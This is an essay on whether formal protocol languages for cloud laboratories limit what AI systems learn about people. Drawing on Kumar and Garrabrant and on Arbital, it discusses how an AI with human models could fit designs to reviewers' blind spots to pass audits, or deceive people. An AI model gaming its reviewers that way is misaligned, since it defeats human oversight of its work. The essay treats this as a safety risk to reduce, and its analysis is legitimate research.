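# Structured protocol languages as narrow interfaces between AI and cloud laboratories

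## Cloud laboratories, protocol languages and AI that knows little about people

A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers order remotely through software, using instruments, robots and usually some human staff. The first customers were scientists who preferred not to buy and maintain the equipment, but AI systems are now customers too. Suppose an AI system studying an enzyme needs to warm a plate of samples to 37 °C for half an hour and then measure how much light each sample absorbs. It can write to a technician in ordinary sentences, or it can send a few lines in a protocol language, which is a formal language for setting out the steps of an experiment so that software can check and schedule them. Examples include Autoprotocol and Emerald Cloud Lab's Symbolic Lab Language.

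The lab treats the plate the same way whether the instructions are a written request or code. But a written request works best if its author can guess how the reader will interpret it, and the reader may reply with a question, a correction or a complaint. Code requires much less guessing, and in the simplest case the lab returns a table of numbers. Some AI safety researchers would like AI systems for science to learn little about people, so it matters to them whether a protocol language keeps information about people out of the exchange better than written instructions do.

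A narrow laboratory interface can keep an AI system ignorant about people only if the system's training data and other inputs are narrow too. A language model trained on human writing has already learned a great deal about people before it sends its first order to a laboratory, and no interface can remove that knowledge.

### How an order reaches the instrument

Two early commercial cloud laboratories, Emerald Cloud Lab and Transcriptic, launched within days of each other (Bio-IT World, *Transcriptic Launches Molecular, Cell Biology On-Demand Lab*, 2014). Transcriptic, which later became Strateos, took orders as machine-readable protocols. From the start, it also offered customers a team of scientists and engineers to help them at every step.

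Emerald Cloud Lab now controls more than 200 models of instrument through one application, according to its *Transcend the LAB*. The company divides a customer's work into four steps: command, run, explore and analyze (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Cloud lab solution empowers access of research tech from miles away*, 2021). In the command step, the customer ships samples to the facility and designs the experiment in the application.

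*Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button*, by Arias and Taylor, describes how Emerald runs a customer's experiment. Both are users at Carnegie Mellon University, where their group builds nanostructures out of DNA. The customer writes function calls and combines them into a longer procedure. Emerald's software parses the calls into instructions for the laboratory and queues them based on which reagents and instruments are available and what each sample requires. Technicians, whom Emerald calls operators, then carry out the protocol together with the automated instruments. When they finish, the software uploads the data.

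The operators are there because the robots can't yet do everything. Some procedures have no automated version, and some machines can't work together on one network. Emerald Cloud Lab's *No Shortcuts to the Lab of the Future* names handling delicate labware, moving large bottles of buffer and loading samples or reagents onto instruments as open problems in laboratory robotics. When Emerald's chief executive showed a Guardian reporter around the building through a telepresence robot, the reporter saw no scientists, only a few staff in blue coats following instructions on their trolleys' screens and keeping the instruments loaded. So software may well turn a customer's code into instructions for a person the customer never meets.

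People do less of the work in newer laboratories, but they are still needed. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (2026) reports that human work was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. Google has a prototype in which an AI designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and revises its designs. Its software keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench and checks for collisions or mismatched containers before it sends a command. According to *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang [张], 2026), researchers still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robots.

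Automated laboratories still need people when something goes wrong. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials overnight. When a jammed rack, a spill or a missing ingredient stops the work, a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert. The student can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Some of these interventions will probably become unnecessary. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), which introduces a shared specification for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment, mentions agents that can in some cases recover from hardware errors without help.

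Faults are harder to diagnose when their cause isn't visible from outside the laboratory. Arias and Taylor compare a cloud laboratory to an iceberg, with the user interface at the top, the back-end software beneath it and laboratory operations at the bottom. The interface generally catches a user's own mistakes and returns a useful error message. A deeper fault can look to the user like bad chemistry, a software bug or an operator's mistake, and Arias and Taylor call working with the company's internal troubleshooting teams "essential" in such cases. Their group lost valuable samples to both software problems and mishandling. Often neither the group nor Emerald's staff could find the cause, and the group had to repeat the experiment in the hope of learning more.

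A routine run might be handled entirely in a protocol language, but a failed run tends to produce a discussion in prose, where people explain themselves. The outbound channel is what the AI sends to the laboratory, and the inbound channel is everything it receives: documentation, errors, records and results. Making the outbound channel formal does not by itself change the inbound one, and the AI does most of its learning from what it receives.

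### The argument for leaving people out

A human model here means an AI's internal knowledge of people that lets it predict what they believe, want, approve of or do. The best-known argument for doing without one comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. The essay is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities across most domains, and the argument it develops at greatest length concerns audits.

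They first separate what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a proposal or looking at it for an hour and finding it sensible. Human models capture these procedures. Their example is a model that predicts very accurately whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome.

Suppose an AI is built to design a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident that the AI is safe, but not certain, so they first run it on made-up city data and study the designs, which look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the developers should trust these designs depends on what information the AI had. If it had information about transit but none about its reviewers, a design that looks good most likely does so because it is good. If it also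 had a model of the reviewers, it could instead have fitted the design to what they approve. The test cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because it relies on human judgement.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. If reviewers pass bad designs only through ordinary mistakes, perhaps 5 per cent of bad designs get through, and the probability that a passed design is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95 per cent. If the system has instead learned what equally careful reviewers overlook, and 80 per cent of its bad designs pass, the probability falls to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent before review.

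The essay makes the same point using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the process that audits it, and an audit is less useful the more it shares with what it audits. The essay compares a student who learns the material with one who studies past exam papers. Both may score well, but the second student's score is weaker evidence of understanding, and the higher that score is, the weaker the evidence becomes.

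Removing human models does not fully solve this. Developers who see an odd design will reject it and debug the system, and over many rounds they will tend to keep whichever version passes their inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it comes from outside the system and acts only occasionally, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every output to its audience.

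The argument applies to laboratories fairly directly. Google's researchers audit a proposed sequence when they review it, and their approval means less if the AI has learned which proposals they tend to approve. Unlike a transit planner, though, a laboratory can test a claim physically. Zhang reports that in one round of work on the protein myoglobin, Google's system appeared to have found better molecules until a control experiment showed that they did not really recognise their target. The result of a control doesn't depend on how much the system knows about its reviewers, but somebody has to insist on running it.

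*Thoughts on Human Models* also argues that bugs could do more harm in a system that knows about people. The first powerful system may differ from its intended design, and its mistakes will draw on whatever it knows. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, a system meant to solve abstract puzzles will be bad at them or do something useless, but one meant to satisfy human preferences may pursue what people most want to avoid. A system with a good grasp of psychology can also deceive people more easily, because it can work out what mistakes they will make and how they will react. The authors also worry that outsiders could threaten a system that cares about human values, that detailed models of people might themselves be capable of suffering, and that predicting agents could give rise to agent-like parts inside the system, though they expect the increase in that last risk to be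 small.

It may some day be feasible to check that a chemistry system never reasons about people, but it seems much harder to check that a system which constantly reasons about people does so only in acceptable ways. Modelling someone to help them involves many of the same mechanisms as modelling someone to deceive them.

### An AI that understands matter but not minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an older form of the idea, an AI that its designers have steered away from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychology of B. F. Skinner's day, when respectable scientists avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. Such an AI would be very good with material objects and technology. The hope is that it could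 still achieve something important enough to change the world's prospects, while being much less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers.

Arbital acknowledges that the restriction is severe. It rules out some obvious ways of getting the AI to help work out what people value, and most of the other problems of building a safe, correctable AI would remain.

An AI that knows little about people could be designed in two broad ways. In the first, the AI would detect when a problem was becoming one about minds and switch to an approved, simplified model. In the second, the AI would run on known algorithms, would not improve itself, and would have capabilities that its builders had shaped to make it poor at modelling people. The first design needs a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model anything that humans have partly affected. In a laboratory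 that covers nearly everything, since technicians prepare the reagents, programmers choose the field names, and scientists decide which results to store. Human monitors could approve each new topic by hand, but Arbital points out that this would go badly if the AI tried to open a new human-related topic every second.

### Objections

In a reply beneath Arbital's article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he thinks the concept is so unlikely to matter that more urgent work should come first. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, which he thinks would require extraordinary coordination and the failure of every reasonable alternative. He also doubts that the restriction makes the problem much easier. If developers have more or less solved the problem of controlling an AI, but trouble starts when it thinks about people, he considers that "a super scary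 bug" and a sign of a deep flaw that would cause problems in some other way.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They admit that it is hard to say what a system without human models is for, because human preferences are the usual source of information about what would be useful. Explicit objectives tend to leave out things people care about, and nobody has a good way to turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling the person who made it. Human models might also be the best route to high performance. Even a task that seems neutral, such as a puzzle, contains information about whoever designed it. Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not intend their arguments to be decisive.

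Critics of the essay have taken both concerns further. On performance, they argue that each bit of information about what people want halves the enormous space of things an AI could do. An AI that gets few such bits can't narrow that space much, so its performance will reach a limit that a better-informed competitor can exceed. Avoiding human models would then make sense only if the leading developers could accept being slower, either because they had agreed to be or because one of them was far ahead.

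The objection about human traces is that a developer who believes an AI contains none is probably mistaken, because people choose the data, build the hardware and decide which concepts are natural, and they are notoriously bad at noticing their own assumptions. Reducing the total amount of human modelling might even make the problem worse, by leaving what remains implicit and harder to find. The usual answer is that the aim is to prevent particular harms, such as manipulation, not to remove every trace of people, and a system can contain a few traces of its makers without being able to manipulate anyone.

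That answer seems right, though incomplete, and it changes what one should ask of a protocol language. Some human information will always get through, so one has to ask how much, of what sort, and what an AI could do with it. Laboratory science is also a fairly favourable setting for the proposal. Specifying "increase the yield of this protein" takes less theory of human nature than specifying "design a good transit system", although people still choose the protein and how much to spend on it.

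### Four kinds of human-related information

"Information about people" is too coarse a phrase for this purpose, and it helps to split it into four kinds.

The term *particular people* covers names, contact details, habits and any other information about an individual. For example, Emerald Cloud Lab complains that many electronic laboratory notebooks still require signatures, a leftover from paper, even though the software already logs every change each user makes. An AI can learn who did the work from either the signature or the log.

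*Roles and organisations* covers who does what and who answers to whom. If a reply shows that an operator passed a fault to an internal troubleshooting team, the AI can learn, without seeing any names, that the team exists and something about what operators aren't allowed to settle on their own.

*Purposes and conventions* covers what people are trying to achieve and how they customarily go about it. An order that tests a compound on liver cells at rising doses suggests that somebody is worried about toxicity. Conventions can be harder to spot. Emerald Cloud Lab describes how its code preserves the rule that one must plug a USB dongle into the flow cytometer, an instrument that analyses cells as they flow past a detector, before switching it on. The rule survives even if the scientist who worked it out has left. It concerns a machine, but it also records a workaround that a person found,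 and dongles commonly exist because a manufacturer wants to control who runs its software.

*Thought and communication* covers how people reason, hedge, misunderstand and persuade. Arias and Taylor observe that researchers at their own bench write down anything that seemed off and take it into account when they judge the result. A technician's note such as "slightly cloudy, probably fine, ran it anyway" contains a useful fact about the sample, but it also shows what the technician notices, how sure they are, and what they will let pass.

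These kinds of knowledge do not all matter equally to the safety argument. To get a bad design past an audit, a system needs to know the reviewers' conventions and blind spots. To manipulate somebody, it needs to understand how people think, and facts about that person would probably help. An organisation chart seems less dangerous than either, though it would help a system know when nobody is watching. A protocol language might keep out one kind of knowledge much better than another, and a single verdict on whether it "leaks" would hide that difference.

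### What training has already taught

The text used to train language models contains all four kinds in general form. A model trained on millions of e-mails, forum arguments, novels and methods sections can learn that people get tired, cut corners and respond to flattery without ever processing a technician's note. Kumar and Garrabrant judged an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world, one that a program builds by rule, to be significantly less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video. They also treated whether to use human models at all as a decision to make at the start of a design, which is long before anyone connects a finished model to a laboratory.

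The AI systems now attracting attention in laboratories are mostly ordinary language models, for which a narrow interface can do least. It can at most withhold local facts, such as who is on shift tonight, which member of staff approves unusual requests, and how this particular team reacts when a run fails. Withholding them may still help, because a persuasive stranger who knows nothing about you is less dangerous than one who has read your correspondence. But nobody appears to have measured how much it helps, and a capable model could make up part of the difference from general knowledge.

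The interface preserves more ignorance in a system that starts out knowing little about people, such as one trained only on molecular structures and simulated physics. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from their sequences, shows that a system with roughly that sort of training can be extremely useful in science, although it does not order experiments. A system that did would need to learn the protocol language, and the obvious way is to read a manual that people wrote for other people.

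## What information theory says about a restricted command language

An AI learns nothing from sending an order to a laboratory, because it composed the order from what it already knew. This is true whether the order is a line of code or a friendly paragraph to a technician. Anything the AI learns about people comes through the inbound channel, which carries what it had to read to write the order, such as the laboratory's manual, and whatever the laboratory sends back.

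Restricting what the AI may write can still change what it reads, because software is less likely than a person to answer in prose. The AI also can't ask questions that the language has no command for, such as who is on shift tonight. The case for a protocol language therefore rests mainly on its effect on the inbound channel, which information theory can partly quantify.

### How much a message can reveal

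Let H be a human fact about which the AI is uncertain, such as which technician is running its experiment, and let Y be everything the AI receives. Smith, in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, a paper about secrets that leak out of computer programs, starts from the slogan "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty". Rearranged, it defines the mutual information between H and Y:

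I(H;Y) = (uncertainty about H before reading Y) − (uncertainty about H after reading Y)

Uncertainty means entropy, the probability-weighted average of log2(1/p), where p is the probability of each possibility. If sixteen technicians are equally likely to have handled a run, the uncertainty is 4 bits. Suppose they work in four shifts of four, and the messages show only which shift handled the run. Four candidates remain, which leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so I(H;Y) is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Smith considers an adversary who wants the secret, but the arithmetic is the same for an AI that isn't seeking it.

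The number of different messages the AI could receive sets a ceiling:

I(H;Y) ≤ log2(number of possible messages)

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a short proof that a message can leak no more information than the logarithm of the number of possible messages. The leak can't exceed the message's entropy, which is greatest when all possible messages are equally likely and then equals that logarithm. The leak reaches this limit only if the messages are equally likely and the secret completely determines which one is sent. In a laboratory, the chemistry would then have no influence on the choice of message.

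A form made up of enumerated fields, whose values come from fixed lists, can carry at most the sum of log2(n) bits over its fields, where n is the length of each field's list. Fields with 8, 4 and 2 permitted values allow 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. This limit applies when every combination of values is legal, and a schema that forbids some combinations has a lower limit. A free-text field with no length restriction has no upper limit on the information it can carry.

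The count has to include everything the AI can observe, including when replies arrive. Smith mentions that the running time of a cryptographic operation can reveal a secret key, and the timing of a laboratory's replies can carry information too. If the AI can see the minute of the day at which a run finished, there are 1,440 possibilities, or about 10.5 bits, which is more than the whole form in the last paragraph. The ceiling also applies to each message separately, so a thousand 6-bit replies could carry 6,000 bits between them, although the AI can never learn more than 4 bits about which of sixteen technicians it has.

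A channel's capacity can be far larger than the amount of information it actually leaks. In an example from *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), a program checks one guess at a random 64-bit password and replies yes or no. The reply has a capacity of 1 bit, but it is almost certain to be no, so it leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits.

A leak that is small on average can still, on rare occasions, reveal the whole secret. Smith imagines a program that prints a secret number in full if the number is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. For a 64-bit secret, the average leak is only about 8.2 bits, but the program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. A program that always prints the last 9 bits leaks slightly more on average, yet leaves the secret practically unguessable. The laboratory equivalent would be an error report that is nearly always just a code but very occasionally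 includes a technician's name and e-mail address.

Smith proposes measuring the probability of guessing the secret in one try instead. A short list of messages also gives some protection by this measure, since N possible messages can raise that probability at most N-fold. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) similarly criticizes averages, which it considers appropriate when a channel is used many times but not when an attacker sees only one or a few outputs. An AI that orders experiments all year is closer to the case of repeated use, so the average is less misleading for it than for an attacker with one try.

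How quickly the AI gains information depends on what it can ask. Smith compares two ways of finding a secret number from yes-or-no replies. Ten questions of the form "is it exactly this?" can sort the possibilities into at most 11 groups, while ten of the form "is it bigger than this?" can sort them into 1,024, even though each reply has a capacity of 1 bit in both cases. This difference seems to be the best theoretical argument for restricting the outbound channel, because a language with commands only for heating, mixing and measuring leaves the AI with poor questions to ask about staff.

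### A status code, a note and a table of readings

Suppose a laboratory can reply to an order with one of 64 status codes, a 200-character note written by a technician, or 312 numerical instrument readings returned by the software.

The status code carries at most log2(64) = 6 bits.

The note's information is harder to calculate, because most strings of 200 characters aren't English. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows up to 4.76 bits per character, or 952 bits for the note, but a reader who knows English can predict much of the text. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon measured this predictability by having a person guess a text letter by letter. In passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, a guesser who knew about a hundred preceding letters was right on the first guess 80 times in 100. Shannon calculated from the pattern of guesses that each new character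 carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, which gives 120 to 260 bits for the note.

Later estimates use language models instead of people to guess the text, and they are close to the original estimate. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, ran a model over 925 Reddit stories and got a figure consistent with one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses 0.77 bits per character for human prose and 0.74 for GPT-5 prose, so a note written by an AI assistant would carry about as much information as a technician's note of the same length.

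Context matters more than Shannon thought. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that text from the web keeps getting more predictable as the model sees more of it, at least up to about 10,000 characters, where their measurements end. The hundredth note in a long correspondence therefore probably carries less new information than the first. But Shannon observed that scientific writing is harder to guess than ordinary literary English, and a note full of sample numbers and abbreviations could well exceed the range.

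If the instrument distinguishes 1,024 levels, each reading can carry 10 bits, and 312 readings can carry 3,120. That is twelve times the upper estimate for the note and 520 times the ceiling for the status code. The comparison with the note somewhat overstates the difference, because 3,120 bits is a ceiling, while the note's figure is an estimate of entropy, and real readings are also partly predictable. Still, it shows that numbers can't be assumed safe on the grounds that they are narrow, and a capacity limit restricts only how much information they carry, not what that information is about.

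Most of those 3,120 bits will reflect chemistry and noise, but a few might carry information about a person. Suppose one technician pipettes 1 per cent less liquid than another, and random error in each reading is 2 per cent. A single reading from each technician would not be enough to tell them apart. However, the averages of two plates with 312 readings each would differ by about six times the random error in that difference, if the errors are independent and the plates otherwise identical. The AI could tell that something had changed between the plates, but not that the change was due to a person, and it would learn nothing about how that person thinks. The note "slightly cloudy, probably fine" is much shorter but would tell the AI more about the person's thinking.

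### What processing can add

Laboratories could put a filter between their records and the AI. The data-processing inequality gives some assurance about this. If Z is computed from Y, and depends on the human fact H only through Y, then

I(H;Z) ≤ I(H;Y)

No editing, summarising or analysis of Y can add information about H that Y did not already contain. This applies to the AI's own reasoning too, so however capable the AI is, it can't work out more about tonight's technician than its messages and earlier knowledge together contain.

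The condition is easy to break. A program that reduces a log to a status code satisfies it. A support scientist who rewrites the log in friendlier English may not, because the scientist may have talked to the technician and also brings their own writing habits to the text. A human editor removes some facts about people from the log and adds others.

How much a message reveals depends on what the AI already knows. A start time of 02:10 reveals little by itself, but combined with a staff rota it may identify one person. The relevant quantity is the information that Y adds to the AI's existing knowledge, which can be larger than I(H;Y), although the ceiling set by the number of messages still holds. The AI's beliefs may also be wrong, so Clarkson, Myers and Schneider argue in *Belief in Information Flow* for measuring how accurate an observer's beliefs become rather than how certain. An AI that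 is wrongly sure that a particular technician works nights becomes less certain but better informed when it receives a plate that doesn't look like that technician's work.

### Non-interference

Computer security has a stricter standard than allowing only a few bits through. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, call one group of users non-interfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. Deleting the first group's commands from any possible sequence of commands must leave what the second group sees unchanged. Goguen and Meseguer intended the definition to cover systems that are partly or even entirely manual, so it can reasonably be applied to a laboratory with technicians.

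No staffed laboratory satisfies non-interference applied literally, though, because without the technician's actions nobody loads the plate and there are no results to compare. Smith describes the same difficulty with elections, where the votes are secret but the published total has to depend on them. This is one reason researchers developed quantitative information flow, which measures how much information leaks and treats non-interference as the case where the leak is zero.

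The standard can be repaired by excluding what the system is supposed to disclose. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes a measure by Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden that leaves out such intended disclosures, like the vote count in an election, and measures only the rest. In a laboratory, the messages are supposed to disclose the chemistry. If C stands for the samples, reagents, instruments and conditions, the standard becomes I(H;Y | C) = 0, which means the messages reveal nothing about the human fact beyond what the chemistry reveals.

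### Swapping the technician

That standard suggests an experiment. Several technicians each run the same protocol many times, using the same instrument and samples from one batch. Researchers record everything the AI would receive, including results, error messages, timestamps and notes, and compare the distribution of these messages between technicians. If the distribution is the same for every technician, the messages carry no information about who did the work. Otherwise, the size of the difference indicates how much they carry. Repeating the experiment with written instructions would show which interface leaks more about technicians.

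The comparison has to be between distributions because two runs by the same person also differ. For the same reason, nobody can establish non-interference by reading one log. The property concerns what would have appeared if someone else had been on shift, so a log without names proves very little, although finding a name would prove a leak.

Analytical chemists already do part of this when they check that a method gives consistent results within one laboratory. Pharmaceutical Technology (2019) reports that such studies deliberately vary the day, the analyst and the equipment, and that one common design has two operators working on two days with two instruments, for example in eight runs. Crossing the factors matters because if one technician works only on Tuesdays with the older instrument, a difference in the results could come from the person, the day or the machine.

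Eight runs would be far too few here. Suppose one technician in the study causes an unusual error message in one run out of a hundred. With four runs by that technician, there is a 96 per cent chance of missing it, and it would take about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Chemists also look mainly at the measured values, whereas an AI would read the error messages and notes too.

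The swap tests only for the fact being swapped. A laboratory might pass the test for technicians and fail it for the support staff who answer questions about failed runs, so each group whose influence matters needs its own test.

### Manuals that stay the same

A manual passes the technician swap because it is the same document whoever is on shift, so it carries zero bits about who that is. But it might contain 100,000 bits about how the laboratory works, what its authors expect customers to get wrong, and what staff will refuse to do, using Shannon's estimate of one bit per character of English.

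One limitation of mutual information is that it is zero for anything that doesn't vary. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Shannon's theory an object that isn't random contains no information, and that the theory assumes observers with unlimited computing power. Real learners have limited computing power and can gain a lot from material that is fixed or follows from simple rules. AlphaZero, for example, learned superhuman play from little more than the rules of its games. The paper therefore proposes epiplexity, a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Random keys in a configuration file have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because they contain no pattern to learn.

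By this measure, the ranking of the table of readings and the manual could easily reverse, because much of the table's 3,120 bits may be noise, while the manual is full of structure that a reader can reuse elsewhere. The data-processing inequality also gives less assurance here because, although it still holds for the question of who is on shift, it doesn't limit how much useful structure a learner can build by working through a fixed text. But epiplexity doesn't distinguish structure about people from structure about centrifuges, so it can't settle the matter alone.

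One could instead compare the manual with those that other laboratories might have written for the same equipment. Any differences would reflect the writers' choices. This comparison would reveal local conventions but miss anything that all the writers have in common.

The technician swap has the same blind spot. Dwork shows in *Differential Privacy* that a useful database can't guarantee that nobody will learn anything new from it about a person, even one who is not in the database. Dwork's alternative measures only the added risk of taking part. If a manual warns that operators often forget to seal plates, an AI learns something about a technician who joins next year, and no swap among current staff will detect it. This is a serious gap for the argument about audits, because a system can get a bad design past its reviewers by exploiting mistakes that all reviewers make.

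Information theory also cannot show which facts about people real messages contain. Suppose two laboratories each use 64 status codes, one to distinguish kinds of instrument fault and the other to record which member of staff stopped the run. Both lists have a capacity of 6 bits per code, so the only way to tell them apart is to read the codes.

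## The same experiment written for a technician and written as a command

Suppose a researcher needs a standard curve for a protein assay. The assay's reagent turns a deeper purple the more protein a sample contains, so the researcher measures known concentrations of a cheap protein, albumin, and later uses the curve to work out unknown ones. This is about as routine and harmless as laboratory work gets. A message to a technician might read:

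> Hi Maria, sorry to spring this on you on a Friday. Could you run a quick standard curve for the protein assay before the reader gets booked up? Start with the 2 mg/mL albumin and do the usual twofold dilutions down to about 30 µg/mL, plus a blank, in triplicate on a normal 96-well plate. Add the reagent, give it half an hour at 37, let it cool and read at 562. If the top wells look too dark, use your judgement. Daniel's group needs the numbers for Monday, and the reviewers weren't happy with our last curve. I owe you one!

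The same experiment in plain pseudocode, which belongs to no real protocol language, might be:

```
run       "protein standard curve"
plate     96-well, clear, flat bottom
dilute    albumin 2000 ug/mL, in saline, factor 2, 7 levels (first undiluted)
transfer  levels 1-7 to rows A-G, columns 1-3, 25 uL per well
transfer  saline to row H, columns 1-3, 25 uL per well
transfer  reagent to rows A-H, columns 1-3, 200 uL per well
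shake     plate, 30 s
incubate  plate, 37 C, 30 min, lid on
incubate  plate, 25 C, 10 min, lid on
read      plate, absorbance, 562 nm
```

The table sorts the message's phrases by the four kinds of human-related information and shows what becomes of each in the command.

| Phrase in the message | Human-related information | In the command |
|---|---|---|
| "Hi Maria" | Particular people | Dropped |
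| "sorry to spring this on you on a Friday" | Thought and communication: the sender expects some annoyance | Dropped |
| "Could you run" | Thought and communication: an instruction phrased as a question | Dropped |
| "a quick standard curve for the protein assay" | Purposes and conventions | Moved to the run's name |
| "before the reader gets booked up" | Roles and organisations: colleagues compete for the instrument | Dropped |
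| "Start with the 2 mg/mL albumin" | Purposes and conventions: the group keeps a standard stock | 2000 µg/mL |
| "the usual twofold dilutions down to about 30 µg/mL, plus a blank" | Purposes and conventions | Factor 2, 7 levels, one blank row |
| "in triplicate on a normal 96-well plate" | Purposes and conventions | Three columns and a plate type |
| "Add the reagent" | Purposes and conventions: Maria knows how much | 200 µL |
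| "half an hour at 37" | Purposes and conventions | 30 min, 37 °C |
| "let it cool" | Purposes and conventions | 10 min, 25 °C |
| "read at 562" | Almost none, since the dye's chemistry sets the wavelength | 562 nm |
| "If the top wells look too dark, use your judgement" | Thought and communication: the sender trusts Maria's eye | Dropped |
| "Daniel's group needs the numbers for Monday" | Particular people; roles and organisations | Dropped |
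| "the reviewers weren't happy with our last curve" | Roles and organisations | Dropped |
| "I owe you one" | Thought and communication: favours create debts | Dropped |

The command drops the names, the office politics and the tact, and it keeps the conventions. The split is this clean partly because the message is invented, so the example illustrates the difference but can't measure it. A hurried colleague might write only "protein curve, 2x from 2 mg/mL, n=3, 37/30, 562", which contains little more about people than the command does. A customer could also name a run "Daniel's curve, URGENT, sorry". To measure the difference, somebody would have to collect a few hundred real messages with their matching orders and have two readers mark them independently.

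The surviving conventions carry some information. In *Changing Infrastructural Practices*, Meckin (2019) reports on two years of observing synthetic biologists in Britain, who usually run experiments in triplicate to allow for error. A 96-well plate has room for four parallel experiments in triplicate, each with a control and seven data points, and the standard curve above fills exactly one of those quarters. An AI that orders from a laboratory like this has to adopt the format, and it could infer from it that scientists distrust a single measurement but tend to be satisfied with three, which tells it a little about what reviewers accept as evidence.

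### What the technician would have filled in

The command includes several details that the message doesn't. The sender didn't mention 25 µL, the 30-second shake, the lid or how long to cool the plate, because Maria would know.

Scientists often call this tacit knowledge, but the term covers both what people leave unsaid and what they struggle to explain. Maria could say, if asked, that she adds 200 µL of reagent, but she would find it much harder to explain how she recognises a well that is too dark. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for knowledge that people cannot readily put into words, such as a sense of what is about to go wrong. A formal language makes the sender state whatever has a field, so it captures the reagent volume but not the ability to recognise a well that is too dark.

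Researchers often leave even the knowledge they could write down out of their protocols. Organisers of a project to repeat Brazilian biomedical experiments asked the participating laboratories for complete protocols, and found that researchers perform many steps from personal experience without ever recording them (*Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative*). One response is to record researchers at work. *Multimodal AI agents for capturing and sharing proteomics laboratory practice* (Skowronek, Nawalgaria and Mann, 2025) describes an AI agent that links written protocols to video and speech from the bench. This may work well, but it would be a poor choice for an AI meant to stay ignorant of people, because the AI would have to watch and listen to them.

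Many of the details a machine needs spelled out concern physical objects. Meckin's robot programmers measured each type of plate with a caliper, because a one-millimetre error in a plate's depth becomes a centimetre in a stack of ten, which can make the robot arm crash. A trained technician adjusts to such differences without thinking. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*, built software that turns written protocols into robot commands. It expands the step "Wash 4×" into 34 commands and "Read OD", an absorbance reading, into 12.

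This mildly supports the idea of a narrow interface. The sender has to predict what Maria will assume when writing to her, but writing the command requires knowing about volumes, lids and temperatures, and a laboratory's software can supply the plate depths. An AI could have most of this knowledge without having a model of humans, although it would still have to learn it from somewhere.

### BioCoder and the gaps in written protocols

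BioCoder, a programming library from 2010, gave early evidence of how much biologists leave out of written protocols. Its developers wanted protocols that a machine could follow without interpreting any English. They encoded 66, averaging 52 instructions each, from textbooks, papers, commercial kits and working laboratories. They replaced vague verbs with points on a scale of mixing intensity: 1 for tapping, 2 for stirring, 3 for inverting, and 4 for vortexing, resuspending or dissolving.

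The translation exposed ambiguities that readers had missed. One laboratory's protocol for extracting DNA from plants included an instruction to repeat the extraction, but didn't specify from which step. The developers informally asked dozens of biologists, who commonly chose step 4, but the protocol's author had meant step 3. Another protocol included a step to wash a pellet with chilled ethanol. A student filled the tube and drained it, but she should have shaken the pellet loose and spun it down again before draining the tube. BioCoder has no instruction for "repeat the extraction", so anyone encoding the protocol has to find out what its author meant.

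The most complex protocol had 225 instructions and took about a week. An undergraduate who had never worked with plants carried it out using the BioCoder version as her only written guide, and her professor judged her results comparable to those of earlier interns who had the original. This is good evidence that the code left out nothing essential, but it comes from one student and one protocol. She also relied on a mentor, whom she asked how to operate equipment, why the protocol called for certain reagents, and whether her results looked right.

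BioCoder still allows some English. Biologists like warnings such as "do not vortex!", which a machine doesn't need, so the developers added a comment instruction that accepts any text. When two students tried out BioCoder, one put a centrifugation step in a comment, where a machine would have ignored it. A laboratory that deletes free-text fields to protect an AI from human information may therefore delete part of the experiment too.

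### Repairing protocols automatically

Language models can now do much of this translation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that generating robot commands directly from prose is unsafe unless they are checked against the equipment, inventory, units and safety rules. *LabCompiler*, a system by Li, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026), adds an earlier check on the protocol itself, because valid code can carry out a badly described experiment.

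LabCompiler looks for four kinds of defect:

- a wrong value or reagent, such as incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C
- a missing step on which a later step depends
- two steps that contradict each other, such as preparing one number of samples and using reagents for another
- an instruction too vague to follow, such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer".

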